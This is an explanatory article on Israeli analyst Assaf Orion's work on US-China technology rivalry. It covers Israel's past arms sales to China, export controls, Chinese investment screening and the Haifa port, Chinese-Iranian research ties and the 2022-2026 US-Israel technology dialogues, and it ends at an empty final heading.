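# Assaf Orion on US-China technology rivalry, AI export controls and Israel

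## Who is Assaf Orion, and what is the background to his work on China?

Assaf Orion is a retired Israeli brigadier general who directs the Diane and Guilford Glazer Israel-China Policy Center at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a policy research institute in Tel Aviv. His work on China starts from a problem for Israel, which relies on the United States for its security but also trades heavily with China. The two powers are competing for military, economic and technological strength, in what foreign policy writers call Great Power competition. Orion treats artificial intelligence as one of several technologies that both powers want, along with advanced chips, quantum computing and biotechnology. He is not an AI researcher, and he writes about what governments should do rather than about the safety of AI systems.

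### From military intelligence to China policy

Orion served in the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) for 32 years. He held command and intelligence posts for more than two decades, some of them in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications and other electronic signals, according to *Assaf Orion*, his INSS profile. From 2010 to 2015 he headed the Strategic Division in the General Staff's Planning Directorate, the office responsible for strategic planning and relations with foreign militaries. In that post he led the Israeli team in three-way talks with the Lebanese army and UNIFIL, the United Nations peacekeeping force in southern Lebanon. He also represented the IDF in negotiations with the Palestinians and took part in the security dialogue between Israel and the United States. He led staff meetings with Pentagon counterparts as well, according to the Washington Institute (2018), an American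 think tank focused on Middle East policy.

Little of this background concerns China. Orion has a first degree in Arabic and Middle Eastern history from Tel Aviv University and a second in public administration from Harvard's Kennedy School. INSS lists no training in Chinese studies or computer science, and his career gives him no special authority on how AI models or chips work. It did give him long experience with the American side of the problem, through meetings with the defence establishment whose objections Israel has to weigh.

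He joined INSS in 2015, according to the institute, though the Washington Institute dates both his retirement from the army and the move to 2016. At first he ran a programme on countering boycott campaigns against Israel and worked on Syria, Lebanon and the Palestinians. By September 2018, when he went to the Washington Institute as a visiting military fellow, he was also directing the Israel-China programme at INSS. The Washington Institute now lists him as its Liz and Mony Rueven International Fellow.

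The Glazer Center grew out of that programme, which INSS set up in 2016 with money from the Glazer Philanthropies. In 2022 the institute and the Diane and Guilford Glazer Foundation jointly made it a policy centre. Its staff do research, train officials and others who deal with China, and make recommendations to the Israeli government. INSS's *Launch of the Diane and Guilford Glazer Israel-China Policy Center* (2022) describes the opening on 1 August, where Orion told the guests that Israel had gaps in policy, skills, knowledge and awareness on China. He described the centre's people as "neither dragon slayers nor panda huggers", which are Washington nicknames for hawks and moderates on China. China's ambassador welcomed the new centre, and Israel's intelligence minister gave the main speech.

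Attitudes towards China have cooled since then. A June 2024 publication on Orion's INSS list argues that China effectively aligned itself with Hamas after the attack of 7 October 2023, and asks whether Israel should change its policy towards Beijing and Taipei.

Most of Orion's publications are short. They are usually INSS Insights, policy papers of a few pages that describe a development and end with advice to the Israeli government. The most recent one on his list, from 3 November 2026, is about the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington. He occasionally publishes longer studies, including one in November 2025 on research papers that Chinese and Iranian scientists wrote together in fields such as missiles, drones and nuclear energy. He has also written essays and joined panel discussions for the magazine Mosaic, which Tikvah hosts, and he gives recorded talks and interviews.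 A good part of his work is about Lebanon and Iran. In December 2024, for example, he and three other experts discussed the ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah for the Washington Institute. INSS attaches a notice to its papers saying that the opinions in them are the authors' alone.

### Weapons sales and American objections

When Israel and China opened full diplomatic relations in January 1992, Israel had been selling China weapons for more than a decade. Yoram Evron (2013), in *Between Beijing and Washington*, traced the trade back to 1978, when the businessman Shoul Eisenberg told Israel's defence minister that he could get Israeli arms makers into China. China was then on Israel's blacklist for arms exports, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin and two of his ministers agreed, partly because the Shah of Iran, a major customer, was losing power. Eisenberg lent officials his private Boeing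 707 to keep their trips secret. By 2000 the two countries had made more than sixty defence deals, conservatively estimated at $1 billion to $2 billion in total.

Israel sold arms to China partly for the money, since its home market is small and its defence industry earned over 70 percent of its income abroad. The sales also gave Israeli leaders a hearing in Beijing. In the 1980s, Evron writes, Israel persuaded China to stop sending ballistic missiles to Arab countries and in return stopped selling arms to Taiwan.

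In 1996 Israel agreed to supply China with the Phalcon, an airborne early-warning system, which led to a dispute with the United States. The Israeli company Elta made the radar and electronics, which were to go on a Russian A-50 aircraft. The crew could track distant planes and ships and collect enemy signals. American officials publicly demanded an end to the deal in 1999, after the aircraft had arrived in Israel. They argued that the Phalcon would shift the military balance in the Taiwan Strait towards China and could raise American casualties in a war there.

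Israeli officials thought the sale could go ahead despite the American objections. They replied that the system included no protected American technology, which the US government never disputed, and that they had told Washington about the sale in advance and won its approval. When China's president, Jiang Zemin, visited Israel in April 2000, Prime Minister Ehud Barak hinted to him that the sale would go through. Israel cancelled it three months later. The Americans had implicitly threatened Israel's military aid, and Barak wanted their support in his negotiations with the Palestinians. China had already made payments on the deal, which was worth up to $1 billion, according to the Middle East Institute, a research organisation in Washington. Kumaraswamy, an Indian scholar of the Middle East, described the affair as Israel's failed attempt to keep both a strategic ally and a strategic customer.

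A second crisis followed over the Harpy, a much smaller weapon. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until its sensor picks up an electronic emission such as a radar beam, then dives at the source with a 32-kilogram warhead. China bought Harpies in the 1990s (in 1994, according to American sources cited by FlightGlobal; Evron puts the sale late in the decade) and later sent some back to Israel for what Israel called maintenance. American officials called the work an upgrade, accused senior people in Israel's Ministry of Defense of deceiving them, and demanded that Israel not return the drones. The Pentagon threatened to shut Israel out of the F-35 fighter programme, according to the Middle East Forum, an American policy organisation.

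FlightGlobal reported that the Harpy had no American-made subsystems. The press agency AFP, in AFP's *Israel, US Resolve Row Over China Arms Deal* (2005), nevertheless described American concern that US defence technology inside Israeli equipment could be used against Taiwan. Whichever account is nearer the truth for the Harpy, the Phalcon case shows that American officials did not need a legal claim on the technology to stop a sale. They had the aid budget. (The foreign direct product rule, by contrast, gives the United States a legal claim over some goods made abroad with controlled American technology.)

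The two defence ministries announced a settlement on 16 August 2005 but gave no details. According to Evron, who drew largely on press reports, the US government required Israel to suspend its defence technology relations with China completely, to hand over a detailed report on past military transfers, and to sign a memorandum under which any defence or dual-use export to China needed American approval. It also wanted the top defence officials involved in the affair removed from their posts.

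In a 2019 reply in Mosaic to an essay by the writer Arthur Herman, Orion noted Herman's point that some American officials still deeply mistrusted their Israeli counterparts, in part because of these sales.

### Controls on goods with two uses

Dual-use technology means civilian goods, software or know-how that also have military uses. For example, the same kind of computer chip can go into a telephone exchange or a military command network. Evron found that integrated circuits and small electronic assemblies dominated the largest category of Israel's high-tech exports to China between 2008 and 2011. These exports all counted as civilian, but some were potentially useful to the Chinese military because China had come to treat its civilian electronics and aerospace industries as a source of technology for its armed forces.

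Governments regulate such goods through export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers. Before the Harpy crisis, the same unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense both promoted arms exports and licensed them. Under American pressure, Israel moved licensing to a separate directorate in 2006, gave the foreign and trade ministries a role in the process, and passed a new export control law in 2007. It also wrote the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list into law, though it has not joined the Arrangement, which is an agreement among exporting countries.

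A company that wants to sell to China must check for itself whether its product is on the list. When Evron described the process, the trade ministry decided on ordinary civilian items within 5 to 20 working days. If officials suspected that an item fell under Israel's understandings with the United States, the file went to the Ministry of Defense, and some exports then also needed approval from Washington. That could take so long that the deal collapsed.

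Israel was so cautious that it banned exports of homeland security equipment to China, which kept its companies from working on the security system for the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Other Western companies did a lot of business there. Critics in Israel complained that the defence ministry was stricter than the Americans. Evron attributes this to officials who had been the main target of American anger in 2005 and did not want to go through it again.

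In his 2019 paper on the clash between the United States and China, *Tectonics, Techno-economics, and National Security*, Orion wrote that since the Phalcon and Harpy affairs all parties have understood that defence exports and even dual-use items from Israel to China are "off limits". This is right about weapons but somewhat too strong about dual-use goods, at least as a description of the law, because Evron describes a slow and discouraging licensing system rather than a complete ban. In practice, the difference may be small for a company that waits months for an answer. Many Israeli technology firms did not apply because they feared losing their American customers if they took on a Chinese partner.

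### The growth of civilian trade

China did not punish Israel economically for the cancelled deals. By Evron's figures, trade between the two countries grew from about $860 million in 2000 to more than $8 billion by 2012. In an essay that the Middle East Institute quotes, Orion wrote that it rose from $50 million in 1992 to $15 billion in 2021, or $22.8 billion by another count. Much of the growth is in Israeli imports from China. These rose from $5.6 billion in 2013 to $13.1 billion in 2022, according to INSS's *Israel–China Trade Slump*. Fadlon (2025) calculated in *Trends in Israel–China Trade in 2024* that they fell by 18 percent in 2023 and rose by about 20 percent in 2024. In November 2026, INSS reported that imports were at a record high and China's image in Israel was at a record low.

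Israel's exports to China are more concentrated. Around 2010, two companies, Intel's Israeli arm and the fertiliser and minerals producer Israel Chemicals, accounted for about 70 percent of them. Chips later became even more prominent. Gal reported in *The U.S.-China-Israel Technology Triangle* that semiconductor trade between Israel and China grew by 80 percent in 2018, as Intel sold more directly from its Israeli plant to avoid US-China tariffs.

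The political high point in relations came in 2017, when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu visited Beijing in March. *How China Learned to Harness Israel's Media and Booming Tech Scene* (Yellinek, 2021) recounts that he offered Israel as China's "perfect junior partner" in technology and spoke of "a marriage made in heaven". The two governments established a Comprehensive Innovative Partnership. Orion argued in 2019 that "innovative" described what had brought the countries together, and that the title avoided "strategic", a word China attaches to many of its other partnerships. In his reading, the governments were expanding trade and technology ties while avoiding their differences on politics and security.

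By this time Chinese companies could get Israeli know-how without buying finished products. Huawei, the telecommunications company, ran a development centre in Israel through a local firm, Toga Networks, and offered high salaries there to experienced Israeli engineers. The computer maker Lenovo invested in an Israeli venture capital fund. The state-owned ChemChina bought 60 percent of Makhteshim Agan, a maker of farm chemicals. That purchase had no direct bearing on defence, but Evron pointed out that Chinese buyers could do the same in other industries. Export licences are poorly suited to controlling such purchases, because the buyer gets the company's engineers and data, and a say in its plans, without any product leaving the country.

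Through investment screening, a government reviews foreign investments for risks to national security and can block them or attach conditions. The concern covers ports, power and water as well as high technology. In 2020 a subsidiary of the Hong Kong group CK Hutchison was among the final bidders to build a large desalination plant in Israel. The American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, reportedly raised the bid during a visit that May, and the contract went to another company soon afterwards.

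## How does Orion explain the rivalry between the United States and China?

Orion compared the United States and China to tectonic plates in his July 2019 paper for INSS, *Tectonics, Techno-economics, and National Security*. Donald Trump was then in his first term and had put heavy tariffs on Chinese goods. Orion described tariffs, sanctions on companies, military signalling in the South China Sea and even summits as surface eruptions caused by a slow collision underneath. He expected their relationship to remain the most important in the world for decades, and the tension to outlast any one president.

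### A contest over technology and security

Orion traced the rivalry to changes in both countries. China had grown fast for four decades while building up its armed forces, and its foreign policy had become more assertive, especially after the 2008 financial crisis. Its leaders had chosen innovation as the main source of future prosperity and had identified the technologies they needed. The United States had spent what he called a "lost decade" on wars in the Middle East. It let China advance unopposed, even helped it rise, and was then surprised and angry at the result.

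Orion thought "trade war" was an overstated label because it put trade at the centre of the rivalry. Trump's tariffs were a way to get better terms in negotiations. To explain the deeper conflict, Orion pointed to the White House's National Security Strategy of late 2017, which defined relations with China as strategic competition and put them at the top of the agenda. The strategy also made innovation, advanced technology and prosperity a pillar of national security, and treated data as an essential resource, like energy. Under this view, a research exchange or the sale of a start-up can become a security matter.

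The threats that Washington saw, in Orion's account, went well beyond the trade balance:

- China was acquiring American technology on a massive scale through espionage, theft, academic and business ties, and forced transfers of knowledge.
- Foreigners were gaining influence over infrastructure, know-how and technology assets, partly by investing in companies or buying them.
- The United States depended on foreign-made parts for essential technologies, including military ones.
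- China was pushing the United States out of the Indo-Pacific with a military build-up and with economic projects such as the Belt and Road Initiative, the infrastructure programme that Xi Jinping announced in 2013.
- China wanted to change the world order and the institutions that the United States had shaped after the Second World War.
- China's authoritarian system, with its centralised economy and mass surveillance, challenged liberal democracy as a model of government.

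Orion's main example was fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, which would carry traffic for self-driving vehicles, robots and armed forces as well as telephones. The US government had cut off Huawei from certain parts and services and charged its chief financial officer with sanctions violations. It had also asked its allies to keep Huawei equipment out of their networks, warning that intelligence cooperation might suffer if they did not. The allies had mixed reactions. Orion predicted that the United States would gradually separate from China in some systems, such as advanced communications, and keep doing business with it in other areas on better terms.

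Orion's list of the next challenges included AI, advanced chips, quantum computing, biotechnology, robotics and space. He did not analyze AI separately. He thought all these fields mattered because of their large economic, security and military potential.

The tectonic image makes the conflict sound more inevitable than the rest of the paper does. Orion also wrote that American politicians of both parties had turned against China and that many formerly moderate China experts had become hawks. One Washington expert told him that the Chinese threat had become "a growth engine for any organization" in the country, since it helped to justify everything from military budgets to factory jobs. Such interests can sustain a rivalry for a long time, but they are weaker grounds for forecasting decades of it than the growth of a second great power, because a president who wants deals with Beijing can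 push against them. Orion did not say how much of the tension he attributed to domestic politics and how much to China's growth.

### Why the allies see China differently

Orion's central claim about Israel is that it and the United States disagree about how dangerous China is. The United States sees China as the main military, economic, technological, strategic and ideological threat to its national security. Israel saw "a certain security risk" from China and had little experience with it. The Israeli government's most recent published decision on the subject, from 2014, put more weight on opportunities than on managing risks.

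This difference causes the friction between the allies. When a Chinese company bids for an Israeli project, Israeli officials may see a small local risk and a good price, while American officials see part of a worldwide contest. Orion therefore divided Israel's risks into direct ones, to its own security, and indirect ones, to its relations with the United States. A deal can pose almost no direct risk and still seriously damage those relations. The Phalcon sale, which Washington opposed because of Taiwan, was an earlier example.

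By 2019 American writers were describing Israel's ties with China as a danger to the United States and as ingratitude from a close ally. Orion cited press reports that US officials had raised foreign investment, the Chinese role in Haifa port and future communications networks with Israel. Israel's existing safeguards, however, dealt mainly with defence exports. Orion compared them to a "well-guarded gate in an open prairie", because the United States and China both kept expanding what they counted as national security. His general rule for Israel was to side with Washington where necessary and work with China where possible.

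### China after the Hamas attack

The war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 gave Israelis a more direct reason to worry about China. INSS's *Facing Off*, which Orion wrote with Roy Ben Tzur and Ofir Dayan in June 2024, found that China claimed to be neutral but had sided with Hamas and Iran. China did not condemn the Hamas attack, and a Chinese official told the International Court of Justice that Palestinians had a right to armed struggle. After Iran fired more than 300 rockets and drones at Israel, China's foreign minister told his Iranian counterpart that the strike was limited and an act of self-defence.

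China's behaviour was less consistent than these diplomatic acts. Its government refused to send more workers to Israel, but Chinese workers already there kept building Tel Aviv's light railway. The Shanghai-owned operator of a port in Haifa donated protective containers to the Israeli army. In May 2024 Xi signed a joint statement with France's president that called for the release of the hostages, although it also criticised Israel and did not mention Hamas.

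Orion and his co-authors attributed China's position to its rivalry with the United States. By taking the Palestinian side, China could challenge American influence and present itself as the leader of the developing world. If they are right, Israel's alliance with Washington is one reason for China's hostility, and Israel's growing dependence on American help during the war made the problem worse. The 2019 paper had treated the alliance mostly as a reason for Israel to be careful with China.

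Their advice changed less than their description of China. They wanted Israel to keep its basic policy but give more weight to security. They wrote that China was "not a good friend" of Israel but not an enemy either, and that Israel must avoid turning it into one, in large part because of trade. Israel traded $17.5 billion in goods with China and Hong Kong in 2023, against about $2 billion with Taiwan, which had openly supported Israel. They saw promise in working with Taiwan, because it makes chips and Israel is good at designing them, but they wanted the cooperation to stay unofficial. If there were a war over Taiwan, they thought Israel would have few options and would have to align with its friends.

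In an INSS survey of May 2024, 35 percent of respondents said their attitude to China had worsened since the war began. About 42 percent called China unfriendly to Israel and another 15 percent called it hostile. Orion was milder when he spoke to Laura Zhou of the South China Morning Post, in *For China-Israel ties, the 'honeymoon is certainly over', policy expert says*. He said that Israel still wanted friendly relations and that "the end of a honeymoon doesn't mean divorce". He added that Israel would manage those relations with its own security in mind, which included American concerns.

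### Chinese research with Iran

By 2025 Orion was studying whether China might be helping Iran's weapons programmes through universities. He had published an INSS paper on the two countries' partnership in 2021, before the war. The title of Orion and Sanchez (2025), *Seven Sons and Mullahs*, refers to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven public universities at the core of China's defence research. The paper cites the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) tracker of such institutions, which now covers more than 180.

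Orion and Jacob Sanchez used Data Abyss, a commercial platform that collects public data, to count 20,875 joint Chinese-Iranian articles published in English between 2006 and 2025. Of these, 753 had authors from the Seven Sons and from Iranian universities, many of which have defence or security links. The platform's language model made a first selection of articles with possible defence uses. The final list had 15 articles, about 2 percent of the 753. Nine were about aerospace, missile propulsion and drones, and two each were about nuclear engineering, naval technology and cyber technology.

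The number of joint articles grew from 2014, rose steeply to a peak in 2022 and then fell. Orion and Sanchez suggested that the partnership agreement China and Iran signed in 2021 might have contributed to the peak. They had no explanation for the fall. The Harbin Institute of Technology accounted for 39 percent of the articles on the Chinese side, and the University of Tehran led the Iranian side with 24 percent.

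Some of the 15 articles are more worrying than others. Two deal with how ammonium perchlorate breaks down when heated. It is the oxidiser in many solid rocket fuels, so the work is relevant to missile performance and safe storage. Both naval articles had authors from Imam Hossein University, which has ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and which Israel bombed in June 2025. Two simulations of flow around cylinders, both by researchers from Isfahan University of Technology and Harbin, are less worrying because such problems are common in civilian engineering. Orion and Sanchez listed the one on square cylinders under stealth aircraft and drones, and the one on rectangular cylinders under nuclear reactors. The choice of category looks rather arbitrary.

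A joint article proves that particular people at particular institutions worked together on a subject, and it can help show who is worth watching. It cannot show that an army used the results, that either government ordered the work, or that anyone handed over secret knowledge. The article is public, and an Iranian missile engineer could just as easily read one written only by Chinese researchers. A partnership may also provide training, access to laboratories and informal advice, none of which appears in a publication database. The roughly seventy Iranian researchers whom the study found listed at Seven Sons universities may therefore matter more than the 15 articles.

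Orion and Sanchez called the 15 articles a "targeted pattern of collaboration", which is more than their numbers can support, because they did not compare Iran with other countries. If 2 percent of the articles that the Seven Sons wrote with Italian engineers, for example, also had possible military uses, the Iranian figure would be weak evidence of targeting. Their stronger argument is that both governments want civilian research to serve their armed forces, a policy China calls military-civil fusion, so work at defence-linked universities probably does reach the military in some form. The count could also be too low, as they pointed out, because it leaves out China's many other defence-related universities. It also excludes articles in Chinese and Persian, and secret work would not be in any such database.

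Shipments of material are better evidence of military help. Orion and Sanchez cited a CNN report that Iran had received about 2,000 tons of sodium perchlorate from China since September 2025, enough to make fuel for roughly 500 ballistic missiles.

They recommended that governments attach conditions to research funding to discourage work with high-risk Chinese and Iranian universities, and consider publicly exposing some collaborations. Dan Murphy of the Harvard Kennedy School agrees that the Seven Sons differ from ordinary civilian universities and call for caution, but argues that American universities should not refuse all work with them.

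In the study, Orion and Sanchez described a narrower gap than Orion had in 2019, but they still named China as the main threat to the United States and Iran as the main threat to Israel. In their account, China endangers Israel largely through its support for Iran.

### The forecast and the 2026 summits

Orion's forecast of lasting tension has held up so far, but it was fairly safe, because he gave no measure of tension and two powers of this size will always have some. The disputes their leaders have failed to settle are a better test of the forecast.

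Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The United States cut some tariffs and suspended others, and China suspended for one year its new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons. EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, judged that the deal calmed markets but left mistrust and the conflicts over industrial policy and technology controls unresolved. This supports Orion's view that trade was never the whole problem, but the truce also shows that trade measures can be a powerful source of pressure in the wider rivalry. Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026) said that China's rare earth controls had shifted leverage and exposed American vulnerabilities. Orion had listed dependence on foreign parts among Washington's fears, but most of the pressure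 he described in 2019 was from the United States on China.

The two presidents met again in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* reported that the White House afterwards endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", but it counted few major new deals. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu found that the two governments meant different things by stability. The Americans presented a set of practical deals, while the Chinese described a doctrine for the whole relationship and warned the United States to take extra care over Taiwan.

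AI became more central to the talks when Xi visited Washington in September. Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the US government had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, thought the summit might prove "a fatal blunder" because both governments and the AI industry had chosen ceremony over action. The channel could still help in an emergency, but it does not settle who may buy advanced chips or who will lead in AI.

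INSS published Orion's paper on the Washington summit, *Stability, Respect, Fairness, and Reciprocity*, on 3 November 2026. In it, Orion examines what the meeting shows about relations between the United States and China and what conclusions Israel must draw.

Trump and Xi met again later that month, this time with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. Kidon and Eyal (2026) reported in *The Triple Summit*, on the Israeli news site ynet, that the leaders appeared to have made no operational decisions and that their statement on reducing nuclear weapons was vague.

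## What does Orion advise on Chinese investment and American pressure?

In his 2019 INSS paper, Orion advised Israel to side with the United States "in every field necessary" and to keep developing relations with China "in all fields possible". That advice alone could justify almost any decision, so he added a test. Israel should accept an American demand when Washington has identified a severe threat to American national security, worked out a response, and asked for unequivocal support. Israel has more room to trade where the United States sees little risk in its own dealings with China or has not settled its policy. He wanted Israel to make its own risk assessment when applying the test and to consult closely with the Americans.

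The United States considers China far more dangerous than Israel does, so under this test Washington sets most of the limits. Israel's assessment matters mainly in areas that Washington has not restricted.

### 5G networks and the Haifa port

Orion applied the rule to Washington's three complaints, about 5G networks, foreign investment and the Haifa port. He thought 5G mattered most to Washington and expected Israel to keep problematic Chinese equipment out of its networks. This required little sacrifice from Israel. In *Watch the Recording of Our Event on Israel's Place* (Orion, Feith and colleagues, 2022), a Mosaic debate about the American demands, Orion said that Israel had needed no persuading on 5G. Israel had no Chinese components in its 3G or 4G networks either, while Britain needed until 2027 to remove Chinese components from its networks. The 5G case is therefore a poor guide to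 how the rule works when complying with Washington requires a large sacrifice.

The Haifa port was a harder case. Shanghai International Port Group signed a 25-year contract in 2015 to run a new container terminal there. At a conference in 2018, a retired American admiral warned that the US Sixth Fleet might stop visiting Haifa because of the espionage risk. Orion judged in 2019, partly from talks with people close to US policy, that the administration took the port less seriously than the other two issues. He thought Israel could manage the risks without cancelling the contract.

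In a November 2022 podcast interview with the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Orion said that the terminal is an 800-metre wharf where 8 to 10 Chinese managers work with about 100 Israelis, and that Israeli security agencies have wide powers to inspect it. He added that no American company had bid for the contract. US Navy ships had called at Haifa three times since the terminal opened in September 2021, which he took as a sign of what the Navy really thought of the threat.

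The visits contradict the claim that American ships would stay away. They are weaker evidence about espionage, because a navy may accept some observation during a short stop. In the same interview, Orion distinguished between Chinese companies that build something and leave, as one did at the port of Ashdod, and companies that stay to operate it. Haifa is an example of the second arrangement, which he said brings more dependence and access and needs more care.

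### A constructive offer to Washington

Most of Orion's recommendations in 2019 were about organisation. He wanted the Prime Minister's Office, normally through its director general, to lead policy on the Israel-China-US triangle, because the ministries and agencies involved had competing interests. He also wanted security bodies and ministries to have more resources for the subject. He said Israel had to hold regular talks with the many American agencies concerned, make its case in Congress and the media, and quickly build up its expertise on modern China.

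Orion's most ambitious proposal was a "strategic innovation alliance" with the United States, to which Israel would contribute its technological strengths. The Washington Institute's *How to Reframe the American-Israeli Alliance*, an extract from an essay he wrote for Mosaic, opens with an Israeli asking an American China expert to stop listing what Israel must not do and explain how it can help.

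Orion (2022) made the complaint more bluntly in *Beyond Chastity Belt and Road*. The title puns on China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme and refers to the demand that Israel have nothing to do with China, though the United States trades heavily with it. Orion thought Washington's three demands were too narrow even for its own purposes. He argued that if the aim was to keep technology from China, the allies should choose means that serve that aim instead of arguing about particular deals.

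### How Israel screens foreign investment

Washington wanted Israel to create a body like the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks. Israel's National Security Council proposed a committee under its own leadership, but Calcalist's *Israel's Planned National Committee on Foreign Investments Up for Rediscussion* (2019) reported that ministries objected. On 30 October 2019 the security cabinet set up an advisory committee under the finance ministry's chief economist. *A Regulatory Mechanism to Oversee Foreign Investment in Israel* (Ella, 2019) attributed the decision to American pressure and Israel's fear of damaging the alliance.

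The original rules are in the Israeli Government Secretariat's *Establishment of a Process and Mechanism for Examining National Security Aspects* (2019), and the procedure began on 1 January 2020. A second resolution, which the Israeli Government Secretariat (2022) published under the same title, replaced it on 12 October 2022. The process now works as follows:

1. A foreign investor proposes a deal that needs a regulator's approval, for example in banking, insurance, transport, communications, energy or water.
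2. If the regulator thinks the deal might harm national security, it may ask the committee for an opinion. The committee can also ask the regulator to refer a deal, but the regulator can refuse.
3. The members, from the finance, defence and foreign ministries and the National Security Council, have 45 days to answer and can take 15 more. The council first consults the intelligence and cyber agencies.
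4. The regulator makes the final decision and may go against the committee's opinion.

Under the resolutions, the committee must be unanimous to send an opinion, and if it sends none, the regulator is to assume that it has no objection. One member therefore cannot block a deal, but can keep the committee from objecting to it. Axios' *Israel forms committee to monitor Chinese investments amid Trump pressure* (2019) reported nearly the opposite, that the representatives each had a veto over deals with China.

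Israel's State Comptroller (2020) found that regulators had no duty to consult the committee and might do so too late to prevent irreversible damage. The 2022 resolution partly fixed this by requiring regulators to discuss with the committee which fields they would refer to it, and public tender committees to seek the committee's opinion early in those fields. Outside tenders, regulators still choose whether to consult the committee. The resolution also made the foreign ministry, previously an observer, a full member. Axios' *Scoop* (2022) reported new thresholds of 20 percent foreign ownership, or 5 percent in especially sensitive cases. Israeli officials described the change as a response to two years of pressure from the Biden administration.

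Investments in private technology companies stayed outside the system. The committee considers only deals that need a regulator's approval, and an investor can usually buy into a software start-up without such approval. Orion and his co-author Shira Efron had criticised this gap in July 2022, in INSS's *China below the Radar*, writing that the government had designed the system to put economic considerations ahead of national security. Yet they thought the main reason for the gap, a fear that more regulation would hold back high-tech, was justified. Chaziza (2019), in *Screening Chinese Investment in Israeli Strategic Assets*, had warned that the committee could severely reduce investment in a sector that brings Israel tax revenue and high salaries.

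It is hard to hold both views, since technology is Washington's main worry. In the Mosaic debate, Orion answered that investment is only one of more than thirty methods by which China obtains foreign technology. He compared even a perfect screening body to a West Bank roadblock without a fence, which people can avoid by walking over the hills. He said Israel also needed to protect data and research, for instance by persuading universities to check their doctoral students and research partners. This is a good argument for doing more than screening, but it does not justify leaving start-ups unscreened, because Orion himself included small, early investments in young companies among China's methods.

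He also thought that Israel's informal handling of Chinese investment worked better than its rules suggested. Chinese bidders had lost tenders for a desalination plant, two light rail lines in Tel Aviv and a power station. The Hutchison group asked the communications ministry for permission to control Partner, an Israeli mobile operator, but never received an answer and decided to sell its shares.

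Chinese companies lost business in these cases, but it isn't clear that the committee was responsible. American pressure, through Mike Pompeo's visit, may have decided the desalination tender. Eiran (2023) wrote in *Israel and American-Chinese Rivalry* that China Railway Construction Corporation was out of the light rail contest in early 2022 despite submitting the lowest bid. Court proceedings revealed that Israeli officials had worried about the company, but it remained unclear whether the worry was their own or Washington's. Quiet refusals may spare Israel a public quarrel with China, but they make it hard for outsiders to check what the policy is.

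### Less investment, more imports

Chinese investment in Israel has fallen sharply. *Trends in Chinese Investment in Israel* (Fadlon and Ben Tzur, 2026) takes the sums below from Israel's finance ministry and the number of deals from the IVC Research Center, a private data company.

| Year | Chinese investment | Share of all foreign investment | Number of deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | – | 76 |
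| 2019 | – | – | 40 |
| 2020 | $1.63 billion | 6.7% | 59 |
| 2021 | $470 million | – | 47 |
| 2022 | $343 million | about 1% | 42 |
| 2023 | about $39 million | 0.12% | 13 |
| 2024 | about $800 million | about 3.6% | 19 |
| 2025 | – | – | 5 (incomplete) |

Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one deal, in which Playtika, an Israeli games company with Chinese owners, bought another games company, SuperPlay, for about $700 million. Chinese state-owned investors have almost disappeared since 2023, and most of the remaining money goes into fields such as medical technology and financial software.

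Fadlon and Ben Tzur attribute the fall to causes including the screening committee, American pressure, China's more cautious investment policy, the pandemic and the war. The committee probably explains only a small part of the drop. The number of deals nearly halved in 2019, before the committee existed, then rose in its first year, and many of the deals were in technology companies that it could not review. Orion told the Atlantic Council that the decline after 2018 had more to do with China's own controls on capital. He added that Israeli chief executives who hoped to sell in America had come to see a Chinese investor as a liability. If he is right, the wish to sell in America may have kept more Chinese money out of Israeli technology than the Israeli government did.

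Trade in goods, by contrast, grew to a record $21.7 billion in 2025, driven by imports, while Israel's exports to China were at their lowest since 2015. Chinese companies also still win construction contracts, including some worth about 7 billion shekels in 2025 to build power plants for the Israeli company Dalia Energy. Fadlon and Ben Tzur conclude that public attention to Chinese investors may distract from Israel's growing dependence on Chinese supplies. In 2022 Orion called Israel's overall dependence on trade with China low, at about 11 percent of its total trade, but noted that particular supply chains were vulnerable.

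### The technology dialogue of 2022

In July 2022 the US and Israeli governments adopted something close to Orion's innovation alliance. The White House's *Joint U.S.-Israel Statement on Launching Strategic High-Level Dialogue on Technology* (2022) named four fields: pandemic preparedness, climate change, artificial intelligence and "trusted technology ecosystems". In place of the fourth, Orion and Efron listed scientific exchanges in quantum computing and other areas, which were also part of the agreement.

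The most important clause for relations with China, on managing risk, committed the governments to coordinate more closely on "research security, investment screening, and export controls". The statement did not mention China, but Orion and Efron argued that one aim was to limit Chinese access to Israeli technology. They pointed out that the two countries' national security councils would lead the talks, rather than their science or economy ministries.

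Some of the ideas came from a March 2022 joint document by INSS and two Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD). After a year of work, the three institutes recommended that the allies compare and align their views of China, set up a working group on technology policy, and improve oversight of new dual-use technologies and investments. They also wanted companies, universities and legislators to take part. Orion and Efron say the document helped officials design the agreement. They were describing their own institute's influence, but the recommendations and the statement clearly overlap.

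The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) records that the dialogue began in Washington on 28 September 2022, under the two national security advisers. Its four working groups met in Jerusalem the following August, according to Israel National News. Israel tightened its investment screening two weeks after the Washington meeting, but American pressure for that had begun much earlier. Export controls took longer. The law firm Herzog's *Publication of Draft Bill* (2026) reported in April 2026 that the economy ministry had just published a draft law for a comprehensive system of controls on civilian dual-use exports.

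By then there was a new framework, a partnership on AI, research and critical technologies that the U.S. and Israeli governments' *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026) launched on 16 January. The partnership is part of Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure technology supply chains among allies. The idea of a technology alliance has therefore survived changes of government in both countries, though the 2022 format may not have.

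### Critics on both sides

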